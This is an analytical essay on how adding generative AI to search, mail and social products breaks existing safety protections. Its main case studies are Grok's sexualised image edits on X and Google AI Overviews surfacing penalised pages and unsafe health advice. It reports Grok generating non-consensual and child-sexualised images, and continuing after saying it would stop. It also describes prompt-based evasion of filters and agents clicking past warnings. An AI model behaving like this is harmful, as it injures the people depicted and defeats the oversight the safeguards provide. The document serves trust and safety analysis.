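# Trust and safety regressions when generative AI is added to established products

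## What a mature product enforces and what a model layer changes

Trust and safety is the work of limiting abuse, illegal content and harm to the people who use an online service. The term also covers the teams, rules and tools involved. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler et al., 2026) describes a field made up of content moderation, platform policies, signal gathering and investigations. TSPA, the field's professional association, also counts staff who deal with fraud, staff who process law enforcement requests, and engineers who turn written policy into software as part of the field.

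Search engines, email services and social networks built up their protections over many years. Since 2023 their owners have been adding generative AI features, such as written summaries above search results, assistants in mail and office programs, and image generators inside social apps. The old protections do not always cover these new features. For example, a search engine may drop a page from its links but still quote it in a summary, or an office assistant may summarise a message whose label forbids it. Software engineers call this a regression, meaning that a change broke something that used to work. We need to know what the old product did with each item to see where regressions can happen.

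### One item through an established product

A web page with a photograph on it passes a series of enforcement points on its way into a search engine. An enforcement point is a step in the product's processing where software or a human reviewer checks the item against a rule, then blocks, down-ranks, labels or logs it.

The first check happens at intake, when a crawler fetches a page, a user uploads a post to a social network, or an email server receives a message. For a crawled page, the software compares the address with a blocklist. Google adds some addresses to its blocklist before crawling them. According to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”*, copyright holders reported more than 1.7 billion links in 2025 that Google had not yet crawled, about 35% of all their requests, and Google blocklisted those addresses to keep them out of future results.

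The software then checks the photograph. It computes a digital fingerprint of the image, called a hash, and looks for a match in a database of known illegal images. Platforms use perceptual hashes, which barely change when someone resizes or recompresses the picture. In the United States, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children passes hashes of child abuse images between companies. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism does the same for extremist material, and its database held over 2.3 million hashes in early 2024, according to Kelley and colleagues.

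Google then checks for spam, using automatic filters and human reviewers who can impose a "manual action" on a site. Google's *Manual Actions report* explains that this means a reviewer has found pages that break the spam policies, and that the search engine usually ranks those pages lower or omits them without telling the person searching. Ordinary ranking is also an enforcement point. Google says its most effective protection is ranking reliable information at the top, and it demotes a whole site when rightsholders send many valid copyright requests about it. Social networks use similar measures. Meta's *Taking action* sums up the company's approach as remove, reduce and inform, where "reduce" means that fewer people see a post. The measures in X's *Our range of enforcement options* include keeping a post out of search results, ranking it lower among replies and showing it only on its author's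 profile.

When an item is displayed, the product controls who can see it and what labels or warnings appear with it. X labels posts whose visibility it has limited. Some of Google's products place a warning screen or an age gate in front of mature content. Office software uses sensitivity labels, such as "Confidential", to specify how a message or file may be used. Data loss prevention (DLP) rules check the label before anyone can share the material or a program can process it.

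After an item is published, much of the enforcement depends on complaints. Hate and harassment vary too much for fingerprints, so platforms rely on classifiers and user reports. The British regulator Ofcom observes that providers normally aim to remove forbidden content once they know what it is, for instance after a moderator has looked at it. Most legal removals also begin with a notice. Google cannot tell whether a page has a licence for the song or film on it, so it waits for the rightsholder to complain. Child abuse images are the exception, and Google searches for those automatically. The last enforcement point is the record of removals. Where the law allows, Google replaces a removed result with a link to the removal request in Lumen, a public database at Harvard.

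All of these checks depend on a handle, something stable that the software can use to recognise the case. The handle may be an address, a fingerprint, a site, an account, or a reader's age or permissions. In some legal removals, it is a particular search in a particular country. The checks enforce what can be called inherited commitments, which are rules, promises or legal duties that bound the product before the AI feature was added and still do.

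### Four ways of adding a model layer

A model layer is a language model or image generator that a company adds to an existing product, with the prompts, retrieval and filters around it. It adds new surfaces, which are places where a user can reach a feature, such as a results page, a reply thread, an edit button, a mobile app or a programming interface. Google, for example, describes AI Overviews, its AI-written summaries above the ordinary search results, as a core feature that users cannot turn off, though after searching they can choose a "Web" filter that shows only links. The same query then has two surfaces, and a rule that works on one may fail on the other.

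Model layers have safeguards of their own. In *AI's Content Moderation Moment is Here*, Gahntz (2023) identified safeguards in the model itself, filters around it, rules of use and decisions about hosting. Gahntz also noted that Snapchat added its own precautions after launching the My AI chatbot in its app. But developers mostly aim such safeguards at general dangers like hate speech and malware. A model trained to refuse hateful requests has no access to a search engine's list of delisted addresses unless someone connects it to that list.

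The mildest addition is a summary of retrieved material, where software fetches documents and a model writes an answer from them. Google fetches pages for AI Overviews from its ordinary search index, using its ordinary ranking systems, and says the AI features also depend on its spam systems. Blocklists, fingerprints, spam checks and ranking should therefore take effect before the model writes its answer. But the summary can omit anything the product adds at display, such as a warning label, an age gate or a notice in place of a removed result. Removals that apply only to certain searches may also fail, because the model generates further searches from the user's question. Google calls this query fan-out and gives the example of a question about a weedy lawn, which triggers separate searches for herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals.

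An assistant inside the product, such as a chat panel in a mail program, can in principle read whatever its user can open. If it works with the user's own permissions, access rights still apply, but rules about how content may be used are more likely to fail. For example, a label may let a person read a message while a data loss prevention (DLP) rule forbids software to process it. A fault in Microsoft's Copilot led it to summarise confidential emails protected in this way. The assistant may also bypass spam warnings and any settings that a moderator or parent applied only to the older features.

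Checks that run before publication can miss images from a generator whose output appears in public. Upload scans don't run because nobody uploads a file, and even if a fingerprint lookup runs, it finds no match for a newly created image. Account penalties are less effective when the posting account belongs to the company, as with the images that Grok posted in replies on X. User reports and takedowns still work, but only after publication.

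An agent goes further and acts for the user. Google gives the examples of booking a reservation and comparing product specifications. It says browser agents may work from screenshots, the page's underlying structure or the accessibility tree, which is the description of a page that screen readers use. Many of an established product's protections are messages to a person, such as a warning screen, an age check or a request to confirm. An agent can click through a warning that its user never sees. It can also make the log less reliable, since the log may show the user's account taking a step the user did not choose.

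### What counts as a regression

A failure counts as a regression when there was a commitment, the old product met it, and the new surface breaks it.

An ordinary model error is not a regression, because it doesn't break a rule the product already had. A summary that gives the wrong year for a treaty is a bad answer, but the search engine never promised that every date on its results page would be right. New harms are not regressions either. In *Your generative AI product is evolving fast*, written for the Tech Coalition, an industry alliance against child sexual exploitation, Potapov describes AI companions that remember their users and build emotional rapport with them over time. A messaging service that adds such a companion may well create a danger, and it will need a new rule, since none of its old ones dealt with a product that befriends its users. With a regression, nobody has to persuade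 the company that the rule is worth having, because the company is already bound by it.

The second question is easy to overlook, but it can change the verdict. The EU sanctioned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in 2022. In May 2024, the European Commission made clear that the ban covers content-sharing platforms and search engines, according to Science Feedback's *Sanctioned Russian media entities and individuals' content accessible on YouTube*. Reporters Without Borders tested whether chatbots complied with the ban in June and August 2026. The Insider reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok reproduced material from sanctioned outlets on request, Google's Gemini did so after repeated requests, and only Meta AI refused.

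ChatGPT and Claude did not grow out of an older platform, so their failures may be unlawful without being regressions. Grok is a better candidate because it is part of X, a content-sharing platform with a prior duty. Gemini's case depends on where a user meets it and on how well Google's older services had kept the ban. Science Feedback had already found sanctioned content on YouTube and other Google products in 2024. If the older services let some sanctioned content through, Gemini would show a regression only if it let through more, so a tester has to measure both. How the sanctions apply to chatbot output is also not fully settled, and Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, a study for the research organisation ISD, asked the Commission to clarify this.

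### A removed result on the old path and the new

Suppose Ana Ferreira, a private citizen of Lisbon, ran a catering firm that went bankrupt in 2008, and a newspaper's report of the bankruptcy is still the top search result for her name. Since a 2014 ruling by the European Court of Justice, people in the EU have been able to ask a search engine to delist results for their name if the information is "inaccurate, inadequate, irrelevant or excessive" and no public interest outweighs their claim. Ferreira asks the search engine to delist the report, and a reviewer agrees.

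Google's *Right to be forgotten overview* describes a procedure in which a person submits the exact address of a page and the name for which it should disappear. Google then delists the address from searches related to that name, in the versions of its results for countries under European data protection law. It also uses location signals to hide the page from users who seem to be in the requester's country. Delisting does not delete the page, and other searches can still find it.

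When a user in Lisbon types "Ana Ferreira caterer" on the old path, the engine finds the newspaper page, ranks it first and compares it with the removal list. The page's address, the name in the query and the country all match, so the engine drops the page and the second result moves up. A historian who types "Lisbon catering bankruptcies 2008" still gets the article, as the law intends.

Now the company puts an AI summary above the links, and the same user types the same words. The model expands them into several searches, one of which is "catering firms Lisbon closed". Because that search contains no name, the removal filter finds no match and lets the newspaper page through. The model uses the page to write its answer, and the user reads that Ferreira's firm went bankrupt in 2008. The list of links underneath still omits the newspaper page. The answer to all three questions is yes. One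 repair would be to test each retrieved address against both the words the user typed and the searches the model generated. Google's overview of the right does not state which of these its own filter tests when it prepares an AI Overview.

Whether there is a regression depends on where the model got the bankruptcy. If it came from a blog that Ferreira never reported, there is no regression, because the old results page would have listed the blog too. The case is harder if the model retrieved nothing and reproduced the fact from its training data, which a filter on addresses cannot catch. The company committed to delisting an address, and strictly speaking it has done so, yet a search for her name again turns up the information the reviewer had agreed to remove from those results. Whether that breaks the commitment depends on whether one reads it as a rule about links or as a protection for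 a person.

### Why a rule fails to carry over

Sometimes the item is new, so no list contains it. Hash matching worked well against child abuse images partly because the same pictures kept circulating; Kelley and colleagues cite an estimate of several hundred thousand. This repetition also made the volume of reports manageable. When a single viral meme produced more than a million reports in one day in 2023, the national clearinghouse coped because software could group the copies. The software could group far fewer reports if they involved a million different generated images.

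In other cases the rule identifies content by its page or file, so it stops working when someone copies or rewrites the text. Maristany de las Casas put 300 queries about the war in Ukraine to four chatbots in five languages, and 18% of the answers cited Russian state-attributed sources. One source ChatGPT cited was an RT article reposted on an obscure Azerbaijani site, which a block on RT's own address would have missed. Reposting defeated address lists long before language models, but a model can also restate the article in new sentences, so that even a search for the original wording finds nothing.

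A third cause, probably easier to fix, is that the new surface never calls the check. In January 2025, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Can Show Sites With Manual Actions In AI Overviews* reported an observation by the search consultant Lily Ray that, about two months after Google had penalised certain sites, their articles were missing from the ordinary results but still appeared in AI Overviews. In *The Twiddler That Didn't Twiddle*, another consultant, Gabe, found the same thing on a site he was analysing. The site's average position for one group of searches had improved from 4.6 to 1.2 under the penalty, because Google's statistics give every link in an AI Overview the position of the whole box.

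Gabe tentatively suggests that some manual actions leave the page in the index and only filter it out of the list of links at the end, so a feature that reads the index directly would bypass that filter. This explanation fits the two months better than a simple delay does, though delays seem to happen too. In a related case described in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overview Index Serving Delayed Compared To Web Results*, the stray link was gone later the same day. The gap may since have closed. Search Engine Roundtable later reported Gabe's impression that a newly penalised site had vanished from the AI features at once, though this was one outsider's check of one site.

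The remaining cause is that most moderation rules were written for content produced by someone other than the platform. X's measures include a label that the author can appeal and an order to the author to remove the post. Copyright removal begins with a notice because a search engine cannot be expected to know what strangers have put on their pages. Potapov writes that generative platforms create content, whereas earlier ones distributed it. One of her questions for companies is whether their classifiers scan the prompt before the model responds, the output, or both. A service that only ever screened what its users sent in may have no output scan.

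## Illegal-image filters when the platform itself makes images

### How hash matching works

Platforms find child abuse images already in circulation mainly through hash matching, which compares a file's fingerprint with those of known illegal files. The simplest fingerprints are cryptographic hashes such as MD5 and SHA-1, which software calculates from a file's raw bytes. Identical copies always have the same hash, but changing a single pixel produces a completely different one, so these hashes miss altered copies. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (2019), a test of Facebook's matching algorithms, notes that child abuse images often gain a watermark, some text or a new format as they spread.

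Perceptual hashes avoid this problem by describing how a picture looks. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, the most widely used, first converts the picture to shades of grey and shrinks it to 400 by 400 pixels, according to *Do You See What I See?* (2022). This discards colour, fine detail and the original size, which often change when a picture is copied. Facebook's PDQ reduces a picture to a 16 by 16 grid of values, then writes a one for each value above the median and a zero for each value below it, producing a string of 256 digits.

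To compare two pictures, the software counts the places where their strings differ. Unrelated pictures differ in about half of the 256 places, while a resized copy differs from its original in only a few. The platform picks a limit in between, say 30, and treats any pair with fewer differences as a match. A higher limit would catch more of the heavily altered copies but also flag more innocent pictures.

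*Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) cites private, large-scale tests in which PhotoDNA's false positive rate was around one in 50 billion when nobody was trying to fool it. The method can be this accurate because it only checks whether a picture matches one that someone has already identified as illegal.

Hash matching never catches a newly generated image, because no database lists it yet. It usually misses an edited photograph too. Suppose someone copies a woman's holiday photo from her profile and has an image generator remove her clothes. If her pose and the background stay the same, the hash of the result may well be close to the hash of the original, but no database lists the original because it is an innocent photo. Hash matching becomes useful only after someone reports the edited picture and a database adds it. In May 2026, Ofcom recommended that services use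 a database such as StopNCII to catch repeat uploads of intimate images shared without consent. That would stop copies of the edited picture, but not the different picture that the generator produces at the next request.

Platforms can still use hash matching to check the photos that users give to the editing tool, which would stop people from editing known abuse images. A similar check could remove such images from the data a company uses to train its model. Complaints about Grok, the chatbot built into X, have raised both problems. Robins-Early (2026), in *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos*, reports a survivor's allegation that Grok used photos of her to generate new illegal images. A proposed class action covered in Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* alleges that Grok's maker, xAI, also feeds abusive outputs back into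 training.

### Checks that can cover new images

A classifier is a model that estimates whether a previously unseen picture belongs to a category. *Metadata-Based Detection of Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2020) lists several designs, including one that combines an estimate of the person's age with a pornography detector. Either part can make errors. For example, a wrong age estimate may lead the system to flag an adult who looks young or pass a fifteen-year-old who looks twenty.

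*Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* describes a machine-learning system for finding abusive accounts that was right about 95% of the accounts it flagged but found only half of the abuse. According to the paper, a system for child sexual abuse would be unlikely to do even that well. Suppose a platform ran an equally accurate classifier on 4.6 million new images, of which 23,000 showed sexualised children. These are roughly the figures that researchers later estimated for Grok. The classifier would miss about 11,500 of the 23,000 and wrongly flag about 600 other images. PhotoDNA would almost certainly flag nothing wrongly, but it would miss practically all of the 23,000.

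For this reason, regulators have been cautious about requiring classifiers. At the end of 2025, Ofcom (2025) was consulting on a proposal for services to detect new abuse material automatically, but only where the tools were "accurate and effective". Ofcom announced stricter rules on abuse material in November 2026.

Platforms can also check the request before the model generates an image. Salvaggio (2026), in *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster*, explains that a company can put limits in the system prompt, the standing instructions sent with every request, or have software quietly rewrite what the user typed. These checks require few resources, but they depend on wording. A filter that blocks "bikini" would refuse a swimwear shop's request but allow one for dental floss, which some of the women in Grok's images were shown wearing. The instructions can also make matters worse.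 Grok's published system prompt stated that "teenage" and "girl" did not necessarily mean a person was underage. Salvaggio suspects this made the model more likely to ignore warnings about child abuse material.

An output check examines the finished picture before anyone sees it, so clever wording in the prompt matters less. But the picture alone doesn't show whether the person in it consented. The same picture of a woman in a bikini might show a willing model, a woman who never agreed to it, or nobody real. Grok already had some form of output check, since it marked some images as not safe for work and hid them behind a click. Salvaggio points out that xAI could have used the same detection to block them.

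A company can avoid the question of consent by blocking all photo edits that put real people in revealing clothing. This rule also stops people from making such edits to pictures of themselves, and it fails when the software mistakes a real person for an invented one. It also doesn't cover users who type a celebrity's name without supplying a photo. Even so, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation, that the biggest AI companies have typically placed strict limits on making and editing images.

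Developers also have trouble measuring how well these checks work. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told PBS that US law makes no exception for research or testing with illegal imagery. A company therefore risks prosecution if it looks for gaps in its safeguards by trying to make its own model produce such images. Pfefferkorn wants Congress to create a safe harbour for testers who act in good faith.

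### How Grok's images spread on X

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok and owns X. Users had complained about Grok undressing women in photos well before the January 2026 scandal, and one post about it in June 2025 drew more than 27 million views. In December 2025, xAI merged its editing tools into X, which let anyone with an account alter pictures other people had posted. X's safety teams had repeatedly warned management about the risk.

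A user could reply to a woman's photo, tag Grok and ask for her in a bikini. Grok's account posted the result in the public thread, where she and her followers could see it. Other image generators usually return a picture only to the person who asked for it, who then decides whether to upload it somewhere. On X, the user did not have to upload the picture, so it did not go through the upload scan.

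Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine, according to the New York Times analysis *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). For comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

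An anonymous insider told Siddiqui and colleagues that X's moderation filters were ill-equipped for AI-edited images. The insider said X had typically found child abuse material by matching it against a database of known images, and an AI edit would not automatically trigger a match. This account comes from a single source, and X did not respond to the Post's questions, but it is what one would expect from how hash matching works.

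### Three million sexualised images

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) gives the best-known estimate of the scale. Musk sued the Center, a nonprofit, in 2023 over its research on hate speech. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026.

Researchers took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok produced on X between 29 December 2025 and 8 January 2026. An AI tool classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised, which suggests a total of about three million over the whole period, or 190 a minute. The sample also included 101 sexualised images of people who appeared to be children. An AI-assisted process picked these out, and the researchers then reviewed images by hand to confirm that the person was clearly under 18. They estimated a total of about 23,000 such images over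 the same period.

Sampling error is negligible for the three million estimate but matters more for the smaller one, which rests on only 101 images and has a standard 95% range of about 19,000 to 28,000. The bigger uncertainty in the three million comes from the tool that sorted the images. The Center reports that the tool had an F1 score of 95%. This score combines the share of the tool's flags that were right with the share of sexualised images it found. A tool with that score could still overcount or undercount by about a tenth, so the true figure could be between about 2.7 and 3.3 million.

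The definition of "sexualised" matters even more. The Center counted any photorealistic picture of a person in a sexual position or situation, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or with imagery of sexual fluids, so an ordinary picture of an adult in swimwear on a beach would qualify. The researchers did not see the prompts or the original photos, so they could not tell whether there was an original, whether it was already sexualised, or whether the person had consented.

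Two other studies used different methods and also found very large numbers. Conger and colleagues ran two AI models over 525,000 images, checked a selection by hand and counted only sexualised images of women. Their estimate, which they considered conservative, was 41% of posts, or 1.8 million images. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) looked at 20,000 images, mostly from the last week of December, and found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of them and someone who appeared to be 18 or younger in 2%. The 2% figure is four times the Center's share for children, but AI Forensics included pictures that were not sexual, counted 18-year-olds and used Google's Gemini model to judge age.

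This evidence does not show how many of the images were illegal. The figure of 23,000 is an extrapolation, so there is no full set of images for a lawyer to review, and the Center's researchers took steps to avoid viewing anything that might be child abuse material. Ofcom (2026), which opened an investigation into X on 12 January, wrote only that the reported images of children "may amount to" such material.

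There is separate evidence of actual crimes, in much smaller numbers. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks abuse material, found that people had used Grok's standalone app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13, according to Indicator. Techdirt reported in July 2026 that police had arrested people for making abuse material with Grok, in some cases after X had reported them to the national clearinghouse.

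### X's rules compared with the images

X had rules against much of this. In January 2026 it restated its "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation, non-consensual nudity and unwanted sexual content. After buying the company in 2022, Musk called removing child abuse material "Priority #1". X allowed adult content, so its rules on sexual images of adults depended largely on whether the person pictured had consented.

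Sexualised images of children clearly broke these rules, as did pictures that undressed a real woman without her consent. Grok had no reliable way to check for consent, and it apparently kept producing images even after a refusal. The writer Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk, told CBS that Grok's replies had recognised that she did not consent and said it would stop, but that it then produced more images of her, some of them more explicit. She sued in January.

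The bikini pictures less clearly broke X's rules, because a bikini is not nudity and whether an edit counts as "unwanted sexual content" depends on the picture and the person in it. X's later ban on editing real people into bikinis was therefore partly a new rule, and many of the three million images may not have broken any rule that X had in December.

The size of any regression also depends on how well X kept its promises before the editing tool arrived. *X continues to host CSAM content* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that a New York Times experiment in September 2026 found users sharing abuse material on X that authorities had already flagged. Hash matching should catch flagged images, so the old filter had gaps too. The January estimates do not count the forbidden images on X from before the tool, so they cannot show how much worse it made things. But X clearly regressed in one respect.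 Before Grok, someone who wanted to post a fake nude on X had to make it elsewhere and upload it from their own account, which X could suspend. After December, X's own chatbot made the picture and posted it for them.

### The repairs in order

X first limited image generation to paying users, on 8 or 9 January depending on the report. The number of images fell sharply, but The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reported that people without a subscription could still edit pictures and undress the people in them. The limit also did not stop subscribers from making the same images. It may have made offenders easier to identify, since paying users leave billing details.

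On 14 January, X announced that it had blocked the Grok account from editing photos to show real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis, including for subscribers. In the same statement, X said it would stop all users from generating images of people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing in places where such images are illegal (Channels TV, 2026). Because this restriction depends on the requester's location, it gives little protection to a woman in a country with a strict law if the request comes from a country without one.

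The block did not work fully at first. The Washington Times (2026) noted multiple reports on 15 January that it was not yet in effect, and TechSpot (2026) mentioned reports that it was easy to bypass. A week later, Conger and colleagues found that the Grok account was ignoring most requests for bikinis but still putting women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

The restrictions on Grok's X account did not extend to Grok's own app and website. On 16 January, Landers and colleagues reported that the standalone app was still generating explicit images. X had said that xAI would apply the country restrictions to the app too, but Siddiqui and colleagues found that people in the United States could still use the app to make revealing images of real people.

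X was also slow to remove existing images. Of the 101 sexualised images of children in the Center's sample, 29 were still publicly available in posts on 15 January, a day after the new block. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* adds that even after X removed a post, the image remained accessible to anyone with its direct address. This part of the problem had little to do with AI, because X could have removed the files and added their hashes to a blocklist.

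Hutchinson (2026), in *X’s Grok chatbot is still generating fake nude images*, reported in June on research showing that users could still make fake nudes with Grok. In September, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found that Grok was still generating child abuse material. *Bármit is mond Elon Musk*, a Hungarian report by PCWPlus on the September findings, says that X had tightened its restrictions on Grok but still could not control what its users uploaded.

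### How X, xAI and Musk replied

xAI first answered journalists with an automatic reply, "Legacy Media Lies". X's safety team then put the responsibility on users, warning that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". This warning treats Grok as a tool, like a camera or a photo editor. Salvaggio objects that xAI shares responsibility for the results because it designed the model, wrote its instructions and published the results on its own platform.

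Musk said in January that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". The Center's estimate does not directly contradict this, because a picture of a child in a bikini would count as sexualised without showing nudity. The Internet Watch Foundation's findings and the arrests are harder to reconcile with the idea that Grok produced nothing illegal.

Musk also said that Grok refuses illegal requests, that "adversarial hacking" of its prompts might sometimes produce something unexpected, and that the company fixes such bugs immediately. Adversarial prompting does happen: Pfefferkorn notes that users find creative ways around safeguards, and Indicator describes Telegram users trading tips for making convincing fakes. But it cannot explain most of what happened on X. The prompts quoted in a report carried by LexisNexis were as plain as "put her in a bikini" and "remove her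 clothes". A worker on Grok's image generator told Siddiqui and colleagues that, starting in the spring of 2025, the bot had complied with about 90% of requests to undress someone. In July 2026, xAI, which was itself facing lawsuits over the images, sued a Grok user over abuse material.

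## Search quality rules, spam filters and blocked queries under AI summaries

X's filters missed Grok's pictures because the pictures were new and matched nothing in existing databases. An AI search summary is also new, but it usually draws on pages that Google has already crawled, checked for spam and ranked. The older protections can therefore still act on those pages, and Google says it applies many of these protections to AI Overviews. They work less well there, mainly because Google designed them for a page of links.

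### How search limited bad pages

Google does not try to remove every page that is wrong. Its rules get stricter as it gives a page more prominence.

Google restricts ordinary links the least. Its overall content policies apply to everything in Search and cover areas such as child abuse material, exposed personal information, spam and legal removals. A page that merely gives bad medical advice does not violate them, so it can stay in the index, and Google relies on its ranking systems to keep it low in the results.

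Google's spam policies cover tricks for deceiving users or the ranking systems, such as buying links or showing the crawler different text from what visitors see. They also bar sites that pretend to offer customer support for a real business or give fake contact details for it.

Google has a higher standard for what it calls "Your Money or Your Life" topics, where poor information could damage someone's health, finances or safety, or society at large. Google's *Search Quality Evaluator Guidelines* (2025) tells the people who grade its search results to ask whether a careful person would look for an expert on the topic, and whether even a small mistake could do harm. When to go to the emergency room clearly qualifies, how often to replace a toothbrush might, and how often to wash jeans does not. The grades help Google judge its ranking systems but don't set the rank of any one page.

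Google applies its strictest rules to features it builds from other people's pages, such as the featured snippet, a box at the top of the results that quotes a short passage from one site. Google says these rules are stricter because people may take this kind of presentation as a sign of quality. Features may not contradict medical or scientific consensus, and snippets also may not contradict expert consensus on civic or historical questions. A site whose snippets often break the rules loses all of them, though its pages can still appear as links.

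Autocomplete, which suggests ways to finish a search, has its own ban on hazardous health claims. Google says that when staff remove a bad suggestion, they also remove "closely-related variations". Google Search is also designed to detect when a person may be at risk of self-harm and show help such as a crisis line.

### Which rules cover AI Overviews

Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) states that AI Overviews follow all the overall content policies and "some" policies for search features. It mentions explicit, graphic and harmful material but does not list which feature policies apply. Google's content policy page links to separate rules for about a dozen features, including snippets and autocomplete, but has no entry for AI Overviews.

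| Rule | Ordinary links | Featured snippets | AI Overviews, according to Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall content policies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Spam policies | Yes | Yes | Yes, explicitly since May 2026 |
| No explicit, gory or dangerous content | No | Yes | Apparently yes |
| No contradicting medical consensus | No | Yes | Not stated |
| No contradicting consensus on civic or historical topics | No | Yes | Not stated |

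The fourth row matters most for health searches, and Google's documents can be read either way on whether the medical consensus rule covers AI Overviews. Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* calls the summaries a core feature "like knowledge panels", and panels must respect medical consensus. But the word "some" leaves Google room to say that the rule does not apply to the summaries. The rule's purpose favours applying it, because if a quotation from a named site needs extra care when it looks authoritative, a summary in Google's own words needs at least as much.

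Search Engine Roundtable (2026) reported that on 15 May Google added a line to its spam policies clarifying that they cover AI responses. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* points out that the update applied existing rules and created no new ones. On that account, the penalised sites that Lily Ray saw in AI Overviews in early 2025 were getting around a rule that already applied, so their appearance there was a regression.

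Google also says that AI Overviews require better sources on health and money, that many of them advise people to consult an expert, and that its systems try to keep them off highly sensitive topics. For AI Mode, its chat-style search, Google says it relies on its older systems to detect searches about self-harm, and aims to show links and existing features instead of a generated answer where appropriate. Because these promises are new, breaking one would be a failure but not a regression.

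One of these newer promises concerns "data voids", searches for which the web has little good material. In 2025 Google said it had made changes to limit AI Overviews on such searches. In *Google AI Overviews For No Search Results & Typos*, Schwartz (2026) found in October that AI Overviews often appear when Google can match no page at all or suspects a typing error. In one example, the summary suggested that the user had hit random keys. That summary was harmless, but it shows that Google will display one without any web results to support it. Google promised only to "limit" such cases, so a few examples don't show that it broke its promise.

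### What a summary leaves out

A list of links shows readers the name of each site, its place in the list and often a date. The title may show that the page is a joke, an advertisement or a forum question. If the first result looks doubtful, readers can try the next one.

When a model writes the answer, most of the details that help readers judge a source can disappear. Suppose someone wrote on a forum in 2014, "Not sure about this, but my doctor said anything under 40 was fine for me." A summary might turn this into "A normal value is below 40." The reader no longer sees that the writer was a stranger, that the post is old, that the writer was unsure, or that the doctor was talking about one patient. AI Overviews link to their sources, but a reader has to open the link and find the passage to recover these details.

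The summary can also change which sites people learn from. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), an audit of 55,393 queries in March and April 2026, found that nearly 30% of the domains cited in the summaries did not appear on the first page of ordinary results. The extra searches that Google's model generates probably explain much of this. Some of the sites missing from the first page may still be excellent.

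AI summaries weaken ranking as a protection. Suppose 1,000 people search for the safe dose of a medicine, and the tenth result gives the wrong dose. If 15 people open that page, only they see the mistake, and most have passed better pages on the way. If the summary repeats the mistake, nearly all 1,000 may see it, with no sign that it came from the tenth-ranked page. Ranking a bad page tenth is reasonable for a list of links, but a summary needs a stricter test because it either uses a page or leaves it out.

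### The Guardian's health searches

In January 2026 the Guardian published an investigation of health information in AI Overviews. Its *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (2026) described a summary that told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Specialists said this was the opposite of the standard advice and could increase patients' risk of dying, according to Health Tech World's *Google’s AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026). The Guardian also found wrong information about tests for women's cancers, which experts feared would lead people to dismiss real symptoms.

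The best-documented case concerned liver tests. The reporters searched for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and got a mass of numbers with little context. The summary took no account of the patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality, according to the Irish Examiner's *Google removes some AI summaries after users’ health put at risk*, a reprint of the Guardian's follow-up. Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust, a charity, said that a liver function test is a collection of different blood tests, and that readers could easily miss that the figures listed in bold might not be the right ones for their test. She also objected that the summaries did not warn that people with normal results can still have serious liver disease. The trust had noticed the problem in early 2025, about a year before the Guardian's story.

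Google first replied that many of the examples were "incomplete screen shots" and that, as far as it could tell, the summaries linked to well-known sources and recommended seeking expert advice. It then removed the summaries for the search above and for "what is the normal range for liver function tests". *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm* (Gregory, 2026) reported the removals on 12 January. Google said that it does not comment on individual removals, works on "broad improvements" when a summary misses context, and acts under its policies where appropriate. *Google removes AI Overviews for liver tests following report on misleading data* (ARY News, 2026) adds that Google said its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found much of the information not inaccurate.

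The charity's main objection holds even if Google's clinicians are right about many of the individual facts. A range from a reputable hospital can be correct for some patients and still mislead a reader who never sees the hospital's explanation of whom it applies to. Google left other summaries about cancer and mental health in place, again because they cited reputable sources and told people when to seek advice.

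The pancreatic cancer summary is the stronger candidate for a regression. Its advice was the opposite of standard practice and so contradicted medical consensus, which Google would not have allowed in a featured snippet. To be sure, we would also need to know whether Google's medical rule for snippets covers AI Overviews and how often snippets had broken it. The liver summaries are harder to classify, because a snippet with a bare table of ranges could have misled people in the same way. However, these summaries did fall short of Google's newer promise to be especially careful with health answers.

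### One question in twenty wordings

The Guardian then tried "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range" (LFT stands for liver function test), and both still produced AI Overviews. Android Authority's *Google AI Overviews pulled over wrong medical advice* concluded that Google had removed summaries only for specific phrases. The Independent reported that Hebditch welcomed the removals but told the Guardian that a misleading summary might still appear "if the question is asked in a different way".

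The following twenty queries, which a worried patient might use to ask about liver results, show how large this gap can be. The first four are the Guardian's searches, and the rest are invented. Liver tests commonly measure the enzymes ALT and AST and the waste product bilirubin.

| Kind of wording | Searches |
|---|---|
| Removed first | what is the normal range for liver blood tests; what is the normal range for liver function tests |
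| Still worked for the Guardian | lft reference range; lft test reference range |
| Small changes | normal range for liver blood test; liver funtion test normal range; normal lft values; normal liver function numbers; liver panel normal values |
| Particular tests | normal alt level; alt and ast normal range; bilirubin normal range adults; liver enzymes normal level; is alt 48 high |
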